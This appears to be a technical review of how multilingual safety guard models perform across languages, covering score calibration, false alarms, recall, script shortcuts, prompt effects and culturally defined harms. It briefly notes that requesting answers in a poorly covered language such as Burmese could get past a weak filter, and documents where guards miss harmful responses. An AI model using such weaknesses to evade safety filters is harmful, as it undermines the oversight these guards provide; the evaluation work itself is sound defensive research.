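In Indonesian and Vietnamese, lowering the threshold enough to restore English-level recall would raise the false alarm rate by only a few percentage points, which looks worthwhile for most products. The same adjustment for Llama Guard 3 8B in Burmese would more than triple false alarms. Llama Guard 4 has no good threshold in Tamil. Raising it until the model flagged only 7% of safe responses, as in English, would cut recall to about 22%.

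Matching English recall is also a modest goal for ShieldGemma 2B. Raising its Vietnamese recall to 50% would increase its false positive rate to about 11%, by the same estimate.

Temperature scaling, a common way to calibrate scores, would not reduce the number of harmful responses a guard model misses at the default threshold of 0.5. Calibration adjusts scores so that, for example, 70% of responses scored 0.7 are harmful. Temperature scaling divides the log-odds of every score by the same positive number, which moves all the scores towards 0.5 or away from it. No score crosses 0.5, so no label changes. To catch more harmful responses, a developer has to shift the scores upwards or lower the threshold.

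### How many labels it takes

Most of the work on calibrating by language published in late 2026 concerns related tasks. In *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested 25 decision models, which return a probability for each option of a multiple-choice question, on seven task categories, including content safety. They set a threshold for each model so that 95% of its accepted answers in English were correct. With the same threshold, 90% of accepted answers in Tamil were correct.

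The models' ranking was also worse in Tamil. The chance that a correct answer had a higher confidence than a wrong one fell from 89.5% in English to 85.3% in Tamil. To restore 95% accuracy, the models could therefore accept only 60% of Tamil answers, compared with 85% of English ones. Guards show the same combination of shifted scores and weaker ranking in Burmese.

Du and colleagues found that a few hundred labels per language were enough to get close to the target on average. Thresholds set with 50, 200 and 500 labelled items gave accuracies of 93.7%, 94.7% and 94.9% on new items.

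*One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested how well three commercial decision interfaces sorted requests to a voice assistant by intent in 51 languages. For one request to tell the time, OpenAI's model chose the right intent with a probability of 0.98 in English, 0.52 in Swahili and 0.30 in Javanese, so a threshold of 0.9 accepted only the English answer. Thresholds fitted to each language to keep errors at 5% missed that target on new items about half the time, even with 500 labels.

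The two results are compatible because a threshold fitted to meet a limit exactly will miss it about half the time, even if the average is on target. A developer who needs assurance has to leave a margin, and that takes more data. Yao and colleagues tried a procedure that accepts a threshold only when the labels support a 5% error limit with 90% confidence. With 300 labels per language, it found an acceptable threshold in 63% and 55% of trials on two interfaces, but in only 11% on the third.

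The same statistics apply to a guard's false alarms. To show with 90% confidence that the FPR is at most 5%, a developer needs at least 45 safe responses with none flagged, because 0.95^45 is just under 0.1. Safe responses are easy to collect. When nearly all traffic is safe, the FPR can't be much higher than the share of all responses that the guard flags, so a developer can limit false alarms with hardly any labels.

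Measuring recall takes the most work because it requires a sample of harmful responses. With 50 of them, a measured recall of 70% has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. If one response in 100 is harmful, a reviewer would have to read about 5,000 randomly chosen responses to find 50 harmful ones. Searching only among high-scoring responses would be quicker, but it would leave out the harmful responses that the guard misses.

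Scores also depend on whether a person or a machine translated the labelled text. In Du and colleagues' safety tasks, accuracy in Swahili fell by 15 points while average confidence fell by only about 3. Accuracy in Tamil fell by just 5 points, but a language model had translated the Tamil toxicity items, whereas people had translated the Swahili ones. In a separate check on the same reading and reasoning questions, models scored higher on a language model's translation than on a human one in all 23 comparisons. A threshold tuned on machine-translated responses may therefore look safer than it is.

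*One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages* (2026), on text classification in low-resource languages, advises calibrating each language separately and never on pooled data. But it also notes that the system must first identify the language, and language identification is less reliable for low-resource languages. A response that mixes Tamil and English has no obvious threshold.

There is little evidence on guards themselves. Bramhecha and colleagues describe IndicGuard's threshold as calibrated because its average F1 is nearly the same for prompts (0.880) and responses (0.885). Similar F1 values do not show calibration, because a guard could reach both even if the scores it assigned to text were far too low or far too high.

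When a guard's scores fail to rank harmful responses above harmless ones, the model itself has to change. Du and colleagues compared base models before any training for decision tasks and found that Gemma 4 was 4 points less accurate in Tamil than in English, while Qwen3.8 was 21 points less accurate. After training on 24,000 English items, Qwen3.8 still had a gap of about 20 points. Replacing a third of those items with Tamil ones cut the gap to 12 points, still well above Gemma's. These tasks are broader than harm detection, but the results suggest choosing a base model that suits the guard's languages before using labeled examples to set thresholds.

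### The script shortcut

Training data can also raise scores for a whole language. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), Astroware AI's report on the guard of that name, describes how this happened in an early version. The developers had translated only harmful prompts into other languages, so nearly all the training text in non-Latin scripts was harmful, and the guard learned to treat the script as a sign of harm. It flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with almost complete certainty.

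To remove the shortcut, the developers paired each kind of harmful prompt with a harmless one on the same topic and with similar vocabulary, such as a request for help with arson and a question about investigating fires. They translated both sides into 46 languages so that script alone would not predict the label. The balance was imperfect, partly because the translating models refused some harmful prompts. Harmful examples make up 45% of the English training data but 29% of the data in Indic languages.

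The developers measured the result on prompts only, because HaloGuard does not classify responses. For the smaller of its two models, the false-positive rates were:

- English: 22.1%
- European languages and Hebrew: 16.2%
- Chinese, Japanese and Korean: 22.5%
- Arabic script: 22.9%
- Southeast Asian: 62.7%
- Indic: 68.5%

*HaloGuard 1.0* calls the fix "only partial" and compares these rates with an English rate of 4.3%, but that figure comes from a different set of English tests. The Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Arabic-script rates are barely higher than the 22.1% in the same results, so non-Latin script in general no longer seems to trigger the guard.

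The two high rates probably describe only Hindi and Thai. For both model sizes, the report's multilingual averages for false-positive rate, miss rate and F1 match, to within rounding, a simple average over the 17 languages of PolyGuardPrompts. Hindi is the only Indic language in that set, and Thai is the only Southeast Asian one.

The developers blame having too few harmful examples in those languages. But a smaller share of harmful examples should, if anything, make a guard less likely to flag text in the language. The misses are also evidence against a simple script effect. If the script only added a fixed amount to every score, the guard would miss fewer harmful prompts, but it missed 5.8% in the Indic group and 8.7% in the Southeast Asian group, compared with 0.3% in English. The guard seems to be worse at distinguishing harmful from harmless prompts in these languages, on top of any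 upward shift in scores.

The evidence on whether script affects how guards label responses is indirect. Llama Guard 4 flags safe Tamil responses far more often than safe Burmese or Thai ones, although all three languages use non-Latin scripts. A general tendency to flag unfamiliar scripts would not produce such different rates. The guard may have a shortcut specific to Tamil, but this can't just be a fixed increase in every Tamil score, because that would not change the AUPRC, which falls from 88.1 in English to 65.3 in Tamil. A familiar alphabet doesn't ensure accurate ranking either. PolyGuard-Qwen 0.5B ranks responses in Tagalog, which uses Latin letters, only slightly better than chance.

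A developer could test whether a guard treats Tamil script itself as a sign of harm by giving it a few hundred plainly harmless Tamil responses, about the weather or train times, and then the same responses in Latin letters. If the harm scores fell sharply, the script would be the likely cause, although the guard may also process romanised Tamil less accurately.

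## How the user's prompt changes the judgement of the response

A guard has to work out what the user is asking for when it judges a prompt, and whether the AI system supplied it when it judges a response. Under the policy in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, a prompt is harmful if it raises a harmful topic or tries to draw out an unsafe answer, and a response is harmful if it gives harmful information or advice. A request for bomb-making instructions followed by a refusal is therefore a harmful prompt with a safe response. The policy in *SingGuard* also covers unsafe confirmation, where the AI system endorses something the user proposed. A guard can't judge a reply like "Yes, that dose is fine" without seeing the question, so most guards receive the prompt as well.

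The prompt alone is a poor guide to whether the response is harmful. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) tested how well classifiers predict whether an exchange is harmful from the prompt alone and from the prompt with the full response. Given only the prompt, Llama Guard 3 8B with no extra training flagged 73% of the harmful exchanges, but only 5% of the exchanges it flagged were harmful. After fine-tuning on the study's data, four other classifiers reached an F1 of 53 or 54 from the prompt alone, so the prompt does carry some information. Still, almost all of the best classifier's accuracy came from the response. These tests may understate the value of the prompt, because the fine-tuned classifiers were trained on both parts and then tested with one missing.

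Some developers require a higher score to flag a response than to flag a prompt. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), which describes a guard of the same name, uses a threshold of 0.5 for prompts and 0.8 for responses in all its experiments, including the multilingual ones. The higher threshold is risky for any guard that gives lower scores outside English, because the guard may miss harmful responses.

### Llama Guard 3 with and without the prompt

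Tasawong and colleagues had Llama Guard 3 8B judge both the prompt and the response in each SEA-SafeguardBench pair. They then repeated only the response judgements with the prompts hidden, so the verdicts on prompts could not change.

With the prompt visible, the guard's verdicts on pairs where both halves are harmful were:

| | Response labelled harmful | Response labelled safe |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt labelled harmful | 55% | 16% |
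| Prompt labelled safe | 4% | 25% |

The guard missed 41% of these harmful responses (16% plus 25%), and it tended to miss the prompt and the response together. It flagged the response 77% of the time (55 out of 71) when it recognised the prompt as harmful, but only 14% of the time (4 out of 29) when it missed the prompt. If the misses were independent, the guard would miss both the prompt and the response in about 12% of pairs, but it missed both in 25%. A developer who uses the same guard to filter both inputs and outputs therefore gets much less protection from the second filter than they would expect from the separate miss rates.

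Hiding the prompt raised the 16% in the table to 26%. Among the pairs whose prompt the guard recognised as harmful, the share of responses it flagged fell from 77% to 63%. False alarms also fell. Among the pairs that combine a harmful prompt with a safe response, the share in which the guard labelled both the prompt and the response harmful dropped from 4% to 1%.

Tasawong and colleagues conclude that harmful prompts encourage a shortcut, in which the guard flags a response because of the question rather than the response's content. The false alarms support this, since guards flagged the same safe responses more often when they followed a harmful prompt. The harmful responses that guards missed are more ambiguous evidence. Tasawong and colleagues argue that harm in these single-turn exchanges is usually evident from the response itself, which would make the prompt unnecessary. But a guard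 can also correctly use the prompt to work out what a vague answer refers to, and the matrices don't show whether guards used it this way or as a shortcut.

Whether to show the guard the prompt depends on how often the AI system gives harmful answers. If the system receives 1,000 harmful requests and answers 100 of them harmfully, the published rates imply that a guard shown the prompt would catch about 10 more harmful responses and wrongly flag about 27 more safe ones. In a live filter, those extra false alarms may do little harm, because many of the blocked responses would be refusals that the filter replaces with another refusal. If the guard is used to grade the AI system, they would make the system look less safe than it is.

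### Which pairs the matrices pool

Tasawong and colleagues do not state which languages or which parts of the benchmark the matrices cover. They appear to have combined the general and cultural parts, probably across all eight languages. Llama Guard 3 8B missed 41% of the harmful responses in the matrix, compared with 27% in English and an average of 37% over the eight languages in the general part. Adding cultural pairs, on which the guard does much worse, would account for the difference. The matrices can't show whether the guard relies on the prompt more in Burmese than in English.

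The pooling matters most for the benchmark's starkest result, that the guard misclassified over 99% of the pairs with a safe prompt and a harmful response. The general part has only 16 such pairs, apparently the same two in eight languages. The cultural part adds 850, but in 830 of those the annotators labelled both the prompt and the response "sensitive". Tasawong and colleagues count a sensitive prompt as safe and a sensitive response as harmful, and they count a pair as correct only if the guard judges both correctly. A guard that treats sensitive material consistently, whether as safe or as harmful, therefore gets all 830 pairs wrong.

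The 99% figure is therefore weak evidence about the case it seems to describe, where an AI system gives a harmful response to a safe prompt, such as suggesting theft when a user innocently asks about buying a tiger. Only 18 pairs in the two parts combine a clearly safe prompt with a clearly harmful response. A developer worried about such responses in Thai or Tamil would need new test data.

### Whether responses are harder to judge

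Kumar and colleagues report that PolyGuard-Qwen 7B has an F1 of 87 on the prompts in PolyGuardPrompts and 74 on the responses. Tasawong and colleagues also found lower scores on responses, which they suggest are harder to label because they are longer, have more complex syntax and depend more on context.

Much of the gap on PolyGuardPrompts could come from the make-up of the test. About 43% of its prompts are harmful but only 17.7% of its responses, and F1 falls when harmful items are rarer. Suppose a guard has a recall of 87% and a false-positive rate of 9.8% on both tasks. Its F1 on prompts would be

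2 × 0.87 × 0.43 / (0.87 × 0.43 + 0.098 × 0.57 + 0.43) = 0.87

and its F1 on responses would be

2 × 0.87 × 0.177 / (0.87 × 0.177 + 0.098 × 0.823 + 0.177) = 0.75

A guard for which the two tasks are equally hard would show almost exactly the published gap. Other combinations of recall and false positive rate that give 87 on prompts give from about 71 to 80 on responses, so the gap is poor evidence that one task is harder than the other.

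Guards that raise few false alarms lose less F1 when harm is rare. Llama Guard 3 has an F1 of 68 on this test's prompts and 66 on its responses, even though harm is much rarer among the responses. The close scores suggest that it judges responses about as well as prompts.

SEA-SafeguardBench has a similar imbalance. Random scoring would give an AUPRC of 58 on its general prompts but 42 on its general responses, so AUPRC is not directly comparable between the two tasks here either. The distance d, used earlier to estimate the downside of a lower threshold, does not depend on the share of harmful items. A larger d means that the model separates harmful from harmless items more clearly. The table gives d for Llama Guard 3 8B, with recall derived from F1 and FPR.

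| Language | Prompts: recall / FPR | Prompts: d | Responses: recall / FPR | Responses: d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 79% / 12.0% | 1.98 | 73% / 7.4% | 2.05 |
| Indonesian | 73% / 11.6% | 1.82 | 67% / 4.9% | 2.08 |
| Vietnamese | 74% / 12.4% | 1.81 | 66% / 7.7% | 1.83 |
| Thai | 71% / 11.6% | 1.76 | 63% / 5.7% | 1.92 |
| Tamil | 69% / 11.2% | 1.72 | 65% / 7.7% | 1.82 |
| Malay | 70% / 12.7% | 1.66 | 64% / 6.9% | 1.83 |
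| Tagalog | 71% / 15.1% | 1.58 | 64% / 9.5% | 1.68 |
| Burmese | 57% / 10.8% | 1.41 | 44% / 7.4% | 1.28 |

The guard has lower recall on responses than on prompts in every language, but it also raises fewer false alarms on them. When both are counted, it distinguishes harmful from harmless responses at least as well as it does prompts in every language except Burmese, though most of the differences are small enough to be noise. These results suggest that the guard flags responses less readily, and they don't support the idea that responses are generally harder for it to judge. PolyGuard-Qwen 7B, by contrast, does better on prompts in English, where the same calculation gives a d of 1.90 for prompts and 1.71 for responses.

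People find responses somewhat harder to label than prompts. Annotators agreed less about responses than about prompts in both the cultural part of SEA-SafeguardBench and WildGuard's English data. However, the Qwen Team found that labelling policies differ more across datasets for prompts than for responses. It suspects that some policies allow borderline prompts on the assumption that the AI system will answer them safely, while others count the prompts themselves as harmful.

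### Whether responses lose more outside English

On average, guards lose about as much accuracy outside English when judging prompts as when judging responses. Tasawong and colleagues report an average AUPRC loss of 5.7 points from English to the Southeast Asian languages on each task in the general part. The prompt average seems to include four classifiers that they did not test on responses. The ten fine-tuned guards tested on both tasks lose an average of 7.0 points on prompts and 7.1 on responses, and five of them lose more on responses.

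The Qwen Team translated both the prompts and the responses in WildGuard's English test data into Chinese with the same system, which allows a similar comparison between the two languages. Across seven guards from other developers, F1 is on average 7.3 points lower in Chinese than in English on prompts and 7.0 points lower on responses.

These averages conceal large differences between guards. The table gives the loss from English in each test.

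| Guard | Southeast Asian prompts (AUPRC) | Southeast Asian responses (AUPRC) | Chinese prompts (F1) | Chinese responses (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 3.5 | 5.3 | 6.1 | 2.7 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 8.0 | 10.9 | 7.4 | 12.3 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 2.8 | 1.1 | 5.0 | 7.1 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen 7B | 7.0 | 3.0 | 0.9 | 7.7 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B (strict in Chinese) | 3.5 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 1.2 |

Llama Guard 4 is the only one of the five guards that loses clearly more on responses than on prompts in both tests. PolyGuard-Qwen loses almost nothing on Chinese prompts but nearly 8 points on Chinese responses, while in the Southeast Asian languages it loses more on prompts than on responses. A developer can't predict how well a guard will handle responses in a language from its results on prompts in that language, even though the averages for prompts and responses agree.

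Judging a response before it is finished seems to reduce accuracy more outside English. A prompt is complete when the guard receives it, but a streaming guard has to judge a response as it is generated. Qwen's streaming guard flags a response as soon as it classifies two consecutive tokens as unsafe or controversial. At the smallest size, in strict mode, its F1 on the English responses in PolyGuardPrompts is 76.1, about the same as the 75.7 of the version that reads the whole response. In Japanese, the streaming version scores 67.8 and the full version 73.6. In Korean, they score 69.5 and 75.2. One possible reason is that Japanese and Korean sentences usually put the verb last, so a half-finished sentence may look more or less harmful than the complete one. The difference between languages is smaller for the larger 8B versions, where streaming lowers F1 by 1.8 points in English, 3.9 in Japanese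 and 3.3 in Korean.

### Refusals wrongly flagged as harmful

A refusal often names the thing it refuses to do and usually follows a harmful prompt, so a guard that relies on keywords or on the prompt could wrongly flag it as harmful. Non-English refusals may contain plenty of text that could lead to this mistake. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) found that refusals in most of the languages it covered included reasoning or ethical alternatives, which makes them longer than a bare "I can't help with that".

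No published test measures how often guards label refusals harmful in each language. The closest figure is for Llama Guard 3 8B, which labelled both the prompt and the response harmful in 4% of the pairs where a harmful prompt received a safe response. Some of those safe responses are refusals, but others are harmless answers, and Tasawong and colleagues left refusals out of the cultural part of the dataset. If the matrices pool the cultural and general parts, 4% is about 50 pairs. Even if all of those were among the 800 general pairs, the rate there would be about 6%. Refusals are therefore probably not a major source of false alarms for this guard on average.

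That result may not hold for guards that flag more responses. The published figures do not show how many of Llama Guard 4's 103 false alarms in Tamil were on safe answers to harmful prompts.

Several studies have tested whether models can recognise refusals. Across 17 languages, PolyGuard-Qwen scored an F1 of 83.6 on this task and PolyGuard-Ministral scored 84.5. On WildGuard's English data, Qwen3Guard 4B found 98.4% of the refusals, with a precision of 83.3%. Azime and colleagues asked models to label responses in ten African languages as refusals or non-refusals. The refusals in their dataset could also be used to measure false alarms, since labelling a refusal harmful is a mistake.

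Guards that label refusal and harm separately make it easy to check live traffic for likely errors. When a guard labels a response both harmful and a refusal, one of the labels may be wrong, so a native speaker could read a sample of these responses. Some would be harmful, because AI systems sometimes refuse at first and then help anyway.

XSTest, a dataset built to expose exaggerated caution, offers some indirect evidence for Chinese. On its responses, WildGuard's F1 falls from 94.7 in English to 83.2 in Chinese, PolyGuard-Qwen's from 63.4 to 54.2, and Llama Guard 3's from 89.8 to 87.9. F1 reflects both missed harmful responses and refusals wrongly flagged as harmful, so either could as easily explain the drops.

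### A prompt in one language and a response in another

Users often ask in one language for text in another, such as writing in English to request a letter in Tamil. Someone trying to get past a weak filter could do the same and ask for the answer in Burmese. The translated test sets keep the prompt and the response in the same language, so guards remain untested on this case. UbuntuGuard did mix languages, but between the policy and the conversation.

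*Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) translated parts of English prompts into Spanish or Chinese and measured how often four AI systems refused. The Spanish translations changed the refusal rate by an estimated 0.5 to 13.7 percentage points, depending on the system, and the Chinese translations by −0.5 to 5.3. The study did not measure how accurately guard models label the systems' responses.

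Harm labels can be unstable when nearly all responses are safe. For one of the systems, one judge model labelled 5 of 2,691 responses unsafe and the other labelled 19, but only one response was in both groups. The judges gave the same label 99.2% of the time, yet their chance-corrected agreement was 0.08. A test of mismatched languages would need enough clearly harmful responses to avoid this problem.

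SEA-SafeguardBench could be used for such a test because its general pairs exist in eight parallel versions. A researcher could attach the English prompt to the Burmese response and compare the verdicts with those for the all-Burmese pair. Llama Guard 3 8B detects far more harmful prompts in English than in Burmese, so the English prompt might well raise its recall on Burmese responses. However, the gain could come entirely from the guard applying its verdict on the prompt to the response. To test for this, the researcher would also have to run the pairs with a harmful prompt and a safe response, and check whether false alarms rose by a similar amount.

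### Responses that mix languages

The published results on mixed-language text come mostly from prompts. Kumar and colleagues tested guards on an English dataset, Aegis 1.0, in a fully translated version and in a version that mixes languages within each text. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* uses this dataset only to test prompt classification. The F1 scores were:

| Guard | English | Fully translated | Mixed |
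|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 67.4 | 62.2 | 66.9 |
| MD-Judge | 83.0 | 42.5 | 74.1 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen 7B | 87.9 | 83.0 | 85.1 |

All three guards do better on the mixed version than on the fully translated one, presumably because some of the remaining English words reveal the topic. MD-Judge, which is much weaker outside English than the other two, improves the most.

Mixing languages does not always make guard models more accurate. On CSRT, a set of attack prompts that switch between languages, MD-Judge's F1 falls from 91.2 in English to 50.0, while Llama Guard 3's stays at about 80. Results may differ for mixed-language responses, because the harmful detail might appear only in the language that the guard handles poorly.

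No recall or FPR figures are available for any of these guards on responses that mix languages, although AI systems do produce harmful answers to mixed-language prompts. *BanglaShield* (2026) tested AI systems on Bangla prompts in native script, in Latin letters and mixed with English. Even when the systems screened each prompt themselves before answering, they complied with about 30% of the harmful and severe ones. A panel of judge models labelled the answers, and Bangla speakers could check those labels and turn the answers into a test set for guards.

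## Which kinds of harm are missed most

Guard models miss responses that break a local norm or rule far more often than they miss the harms in general benchmarks, and most of this drop in accuracy also occurs in English. No published results appear to break down guards' errors on responses by both harm category and language, so it is unknown which standard categories, such as hate speech or self-harm, guards miss most in languages other than English.

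### Standard harm categories

SEA-SafeguardBench (Tasawong and colleagues) reports results by language and country. BabelSafe (Zhao and colleagues) reports them by type of text and, for one guard, by language. Neither gives recall for any standard harm category, so the harmful Burmese responses that guards miss could be mostly instructions for crimes, mostly bad medical advice or mostly insults.

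The existing test sets are also too small to rank the harm categories reliably. PolyGuardPrompts has about 305 harmful responses per language, and the general part of SEA-SafeguardBench has 251. If these were split equally among 14 categories, each category would have about 20, and a measured recall of 70% would have a margin of error of about 20 points either way. Rare categories would have fewer. Pooling the languages would add little, because every language has translations of the same responses.

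Llama Guard 3 also helped assign the category labels in PolyGuardPrompts, so a ranking of the most missed categories would partly reflect how that guard sorts harms. If it tends to miss privacy violations, it may also have failed to label them as such, which would hide some of its misses in that category.

Guards also cover different harms. ShieldGemma has four categories: sexually explicit content, dangerous content, harassment and hate speech. Llama Guard 3 has 14, including defamation, privacy, intellectual property and elections. A ranking based on ShieldGemma's misses would put defamation, privacy, intellectual property and elections near the top simply because ShieldGemma's policy leaves them out. ShieldGemma 9B's recall on PolyGuardPrompts responses is 32%, which could mean that it misses about two-thirds of every kind of harm. But if only 40% of the harmful responses fall under its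 categories, it could be catching 80% of those and none of the others.

Longer lists of harm categories also differ between benchmarks and guard models. SEA-SafeguardBench's guide for people writing harmful prompts includes taboos and misinformation, which are not categories in Llama Guard 3. A fair ranking would test each guard only on harms its own policy covers and compare languages within one category.

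Scores for naming the right category can also mislead, because they give guards credit for labelling safe texts as safe. The correct list of violated categories for a safe text is empty, and about 82% of the responses in PolyGuardPrompts are safe. A program that labelled everything safe would therefore match the correct list about 82% of the time without detecting any harm. Kumar and colleagues, who built PolyGuard, attribute Llama Guard 3's high category-match score to its predicting "safe" most of the time. Recall within each category would be more useful. For privacy, that would be the share of privacy-violating responses that the guard flags under any category. Any category counts because a filter blocks the response whichever one the guard names.

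### Harms defined by local culture

The cultural part of SEA-SafeguardBench gives much better evidence about one kind of harm, the breach of local norms such as alms-giving traditions in Myanmar. The prompts ask for text that encourages such a breach, gives instructions for it, or presents it as proper. Every response exists in both English and a local language, so researchers can separate the effect of the content from the effect of the language.

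Content affects the results more than language does. Averaged over the models tested, AUPRC on responses is about 21 points lower in the cultural part than in the general part, both in English and in the local languages. Switching from English to the local languages lowers AUPRC by about 6 points in either part. The share of responses counted as harmful is similar in the two parts (42% and 39%), so it explains little of the 21-point gap.

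Llama Guard 3 8B has nearly equal F1 scores on the cultural responses in English (21.2) and in the local languages (21.8). These scores depend mostly on the "sensitive" responses, which make up 492 of the 582 responses counted as harmful in each version. Without them, F1 is higher in English (43.5) than in the local languages (35.7).

That gap rests on very few responses. The F1 and FPR for each country are enough to work out how many harmful responses the guard caught. Thailand's part has 21 clearly harmful responses and 137 safe ones. An FPR of 1.5% means two false alarms, and an F1 of 60.6 then requires 10 correct catches. Over all seven countries, Llama Guard 3 8B caught 32 of the 90 clearly harmful responses in English and 29 in the local languages. The average F1 magnifies this difference because it gives each country equal weight, and Myanmar has only four clearly harmful responses.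 (The total of 90 includes four Singapore responses that are missing from the published label counts. The F1 scores fit only if those four were clearly harmful.)

The table shows the same calculation for seven models. Recall covers only the clearly harmful responses, the FPRs are as published, and all figures are percentages.

| Model | General, English: recall / FPR | Cultural, English: recall / FPR | Cultural, local: recall / FPR | Sensitive responses flagged: English / local |
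|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 9B | 53 / 8.6 | 6 / 0.1 | 4 / 0.1 | 1 / 0 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 67 / 6.9 | 13 / 0.5 | 13 / 5.7 | 1 / 10 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 73 / 7.4 | 36 / 1.7 | 32 / 2.3 | 8 / 10 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 87 / 22.6 | 56 / 7.3 | 53 / 8.2 | 21 / 21 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen 7B | 89 / 32.1 | 59 / 3.9 | 53 / 16.8 | 20 / 34 |
| PolyGuard-Ministral 8B | 92 / 33.8 | 62 / 7.3 | 51 / 7.3 | 28 / 23 |
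| Gemma 3 27B | 95 / 46.1 | 70 / 11.4 | 57 / 6.6 | 41 / 21 |

In English, recall is 25 to 54 points lower on cultural content than on general content. Switching from English to the local languages lowers recall by at most 13 points. The larger drops between languages, for PolyGuard-Ministral and Gemma 3 27B, may be real, but with only 90 responses the smaller ones could easily be noise.

All seven models also flag fewer safe responses in the cultural part, which suggests that they give this material lower scores in general. In the general part, Llama Guard 3 8B flags 7.4% of safe responses and has a recall of 73%. If its threshold were low enough to flag 7.4% of safe responses in the cultural part too, it would catch about 60% of the clearly harmful English responses there, by the bell-curve estimate used earlier. Low scores could therefore account for about two-thirds of its drop in recall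 on cultural content, and a weaker ability to rank harmful responses above safe ones could account for the rest.

Counting sensitive responses as harmful can make a guard model seem better in another language when it is worse. With sensitive responses counted as harmful, PolyGuard-Qwen 7B's F1 on the Myanmar responses rises from 27.2 in English to 62.9 in Burmese. Without them, it falls from 46.2 in English to 6.8 in Burmese. In Burmese, the model flags 72% of the safe responses and most of the sensitive ones, which raises its F1 when the sensitive ones count as harmful.

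Some sensitive material may have no correct label. Tasawong and colleagues give the example of criticism of Thailand's royal family, which some annotators considered safe and others unsafe. It is a crime to insult the family but not to criticise it. A developer has to decide whether to block such text before a recall figure for it is of much use.

Local names and places do not seem to be the main difficulty. On clearly safe or clearly harmful prompts that mention local festivals, landmarks or public figures, Llama Guard 3 8B has an AUPRC of 97.3 in English and 95.7 in the local languages. These scores are for prompts rather than responses, but they suggest that guards detect familiar harms in unfamiliar settings.

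The culturally adapted items in the CultureGuard test set, on which PolyGuard scores higher in the other languages than in English, also support this. The adaptation changed names and settings but kept the intent of each item. In Joshi and colleagues' example for India, a request for a joke about Jews becomes a request for one about Sardars, a term for Sikh men. The joke would be hateful in either version, so the item doesn't test knowledge of a rule that exists only in India.

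Some of the adaptations were superficial. The adapting model sometimes returned the text unchanged, and GPT-4o rated the adaptations 3.74 out of 5 on average. This may be one reason training on adapted examples worked no better than training on plain translations.

Misses on cultural content also affect safety benchmark scores. To grade AI systems' answers to the cultural prompts, Tasawong and colleagues used PolyGuard-Ministral in English and Gemma 3 27B in the local languages. On the benchmark's own 1,505 cultural responses, PolyGuard-Ministral flags about 17.5% of the English versions and Gemma 3 27B flags about 14.4% of the local-language ones. An AI system that gave the same answers in both would therefore look about 3 points safer outside English. The graders labelled 85.9% of Llama 3.1 70B's English answers safe and 83.0% of its local-language ones, so its true drop in safety outside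 English may be larger than 2.9 points.

### Training on local norms and asking about them

SEA-Guard is the main attempt to teach a guard these norms. Tasawong and colleagues generated its training data from combinations of a topic, a country, a type of prompt and a target label. They also gave the model that wrote the data a persona, such as someone of a certain age and country, because neighbouring countries share festivals but not always customs. For example, people bathe Buddha images at the start of the Songkran festival in Myanmar but at the end in Thailand.

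A language model labelled the data by judging each item ten times on a five-step scale from safe to harmful. The average gave a harm score between 0 and 1. Items scoring below 0.33 were labelled "safe", those above 0.66 "harmful", and the rest "sensitive". Repeating the judgement was meant to capture uncertainty that a single confident answer would hide.

On the benchmark's cultural responses, with sensitive ones counted as harmful, the AUPRC scores were:

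| Guard | English | Local languages |
|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 27B | 62.8 | 58.2 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 68.0 | 65.2 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 74.4 | 71.1 |
| SEA-Guard 12B | 75.4 | 73.2 |

SEA-Guard's lead over Qwen3Guard is small. The SEA-SafeguardBench paper reports scores of 72.6 in English and 72.9 in the local languages for Qwen3Guard 8B on the same responses, so repeating the test changed its scores by about as much as SEA-Guard's lead. SEA-Guard should also have an advantage here, because largely the same team built its training data and the benchmark, covering the same countries and using the same three labels.

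The training helped much more on cultural prompts, where SEA-Guard 12B scores 61.7 in the local languages, compared with 47.6 for Qwen3Guard 8B. Part of the difference between prompts and responses may come from how sensitive items are counted. Sensitive prompts count as safe, so a guard does well by picking out the clearly harmful ones. But sensitive responses count as harmful, so the score depends mostly on separating them from safe responses, and the SEA-Guard paper reports that every model it examined had trouble with the sensitive category. SEA-Guard may therefore be better at catching clearly harmful responses than its AUPRC suggests, but it has no published recall or FPR figures that would settle the question.

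Specialising also involves a trade-off. Tasawong and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that adding general safety data to the training set made the guard worse on cultural content. Even so, SEA-Guard 12B's AUPRC on general responses is within about a point of Qwen3Guard 8B's, in both English and the local languages.

AUPRC can be misleading on this cultural test. Google's Model Armor has an English AUPRC of 69.4, higher than ShieldGemma 27B's, but its F1 is only 0.5. In the Philippine part, 26% of the responses count as harmful, and Model Armor's AUPRC is 63.0, exactly halfway between 26 and 100. A filter that gives every response the same score gets this result when the evaluator joins the ends of the precision-recall curve with a straight line. The step-by-step formula given earlier would produce 26. The 63.0 therefore comes from the method of calculation and doesn't show that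 Model Armor can rank the responses.

A cheaper approach is to ask a model to consider local norms. Tasawong and colleagues tried this with three general-purpose models. They added "cultural consideration" to the instructions and named the relevant culture alongside each conversation. AUPRC on the cultural responses changed as follows:

| Model | English | Local languages |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-SEA-LION-v4 27B | +2.3 | +3.2 |
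| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.2 | +0.9 |
| GPT-4o | +2.8 | +0.6 |

Gemma-SEA-LION was trained on extensive Southeast Asian text, and Tasawong and colleagues conclude that the instruction helps only a model that has already learned about the region. GPT-4o's gain in English, the second largest in the table, fits this explanation less well. The experiment was also a weak test of what instructions can do, because the instruction named the culture but did not state the norm, and the list of harm categories stayed the same. A model told to consider Myanmar still had to recognize that the country's alms-giving traditions mattered and then assign the violation to one of 14 unrelated categories.

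### Harms defined by local law

BabelSafe tests guards on rules taken from AI laws and policies, and the guards miss most of its harmful responses. The table gives recall and FPR, in percent, over all 13 language settings. An FPR shown as 0 is below 0.5%.

| Guard | Rule supplied? | Recall | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI omni-moderation | No | 1 | 0 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | No | 3 | 0 |
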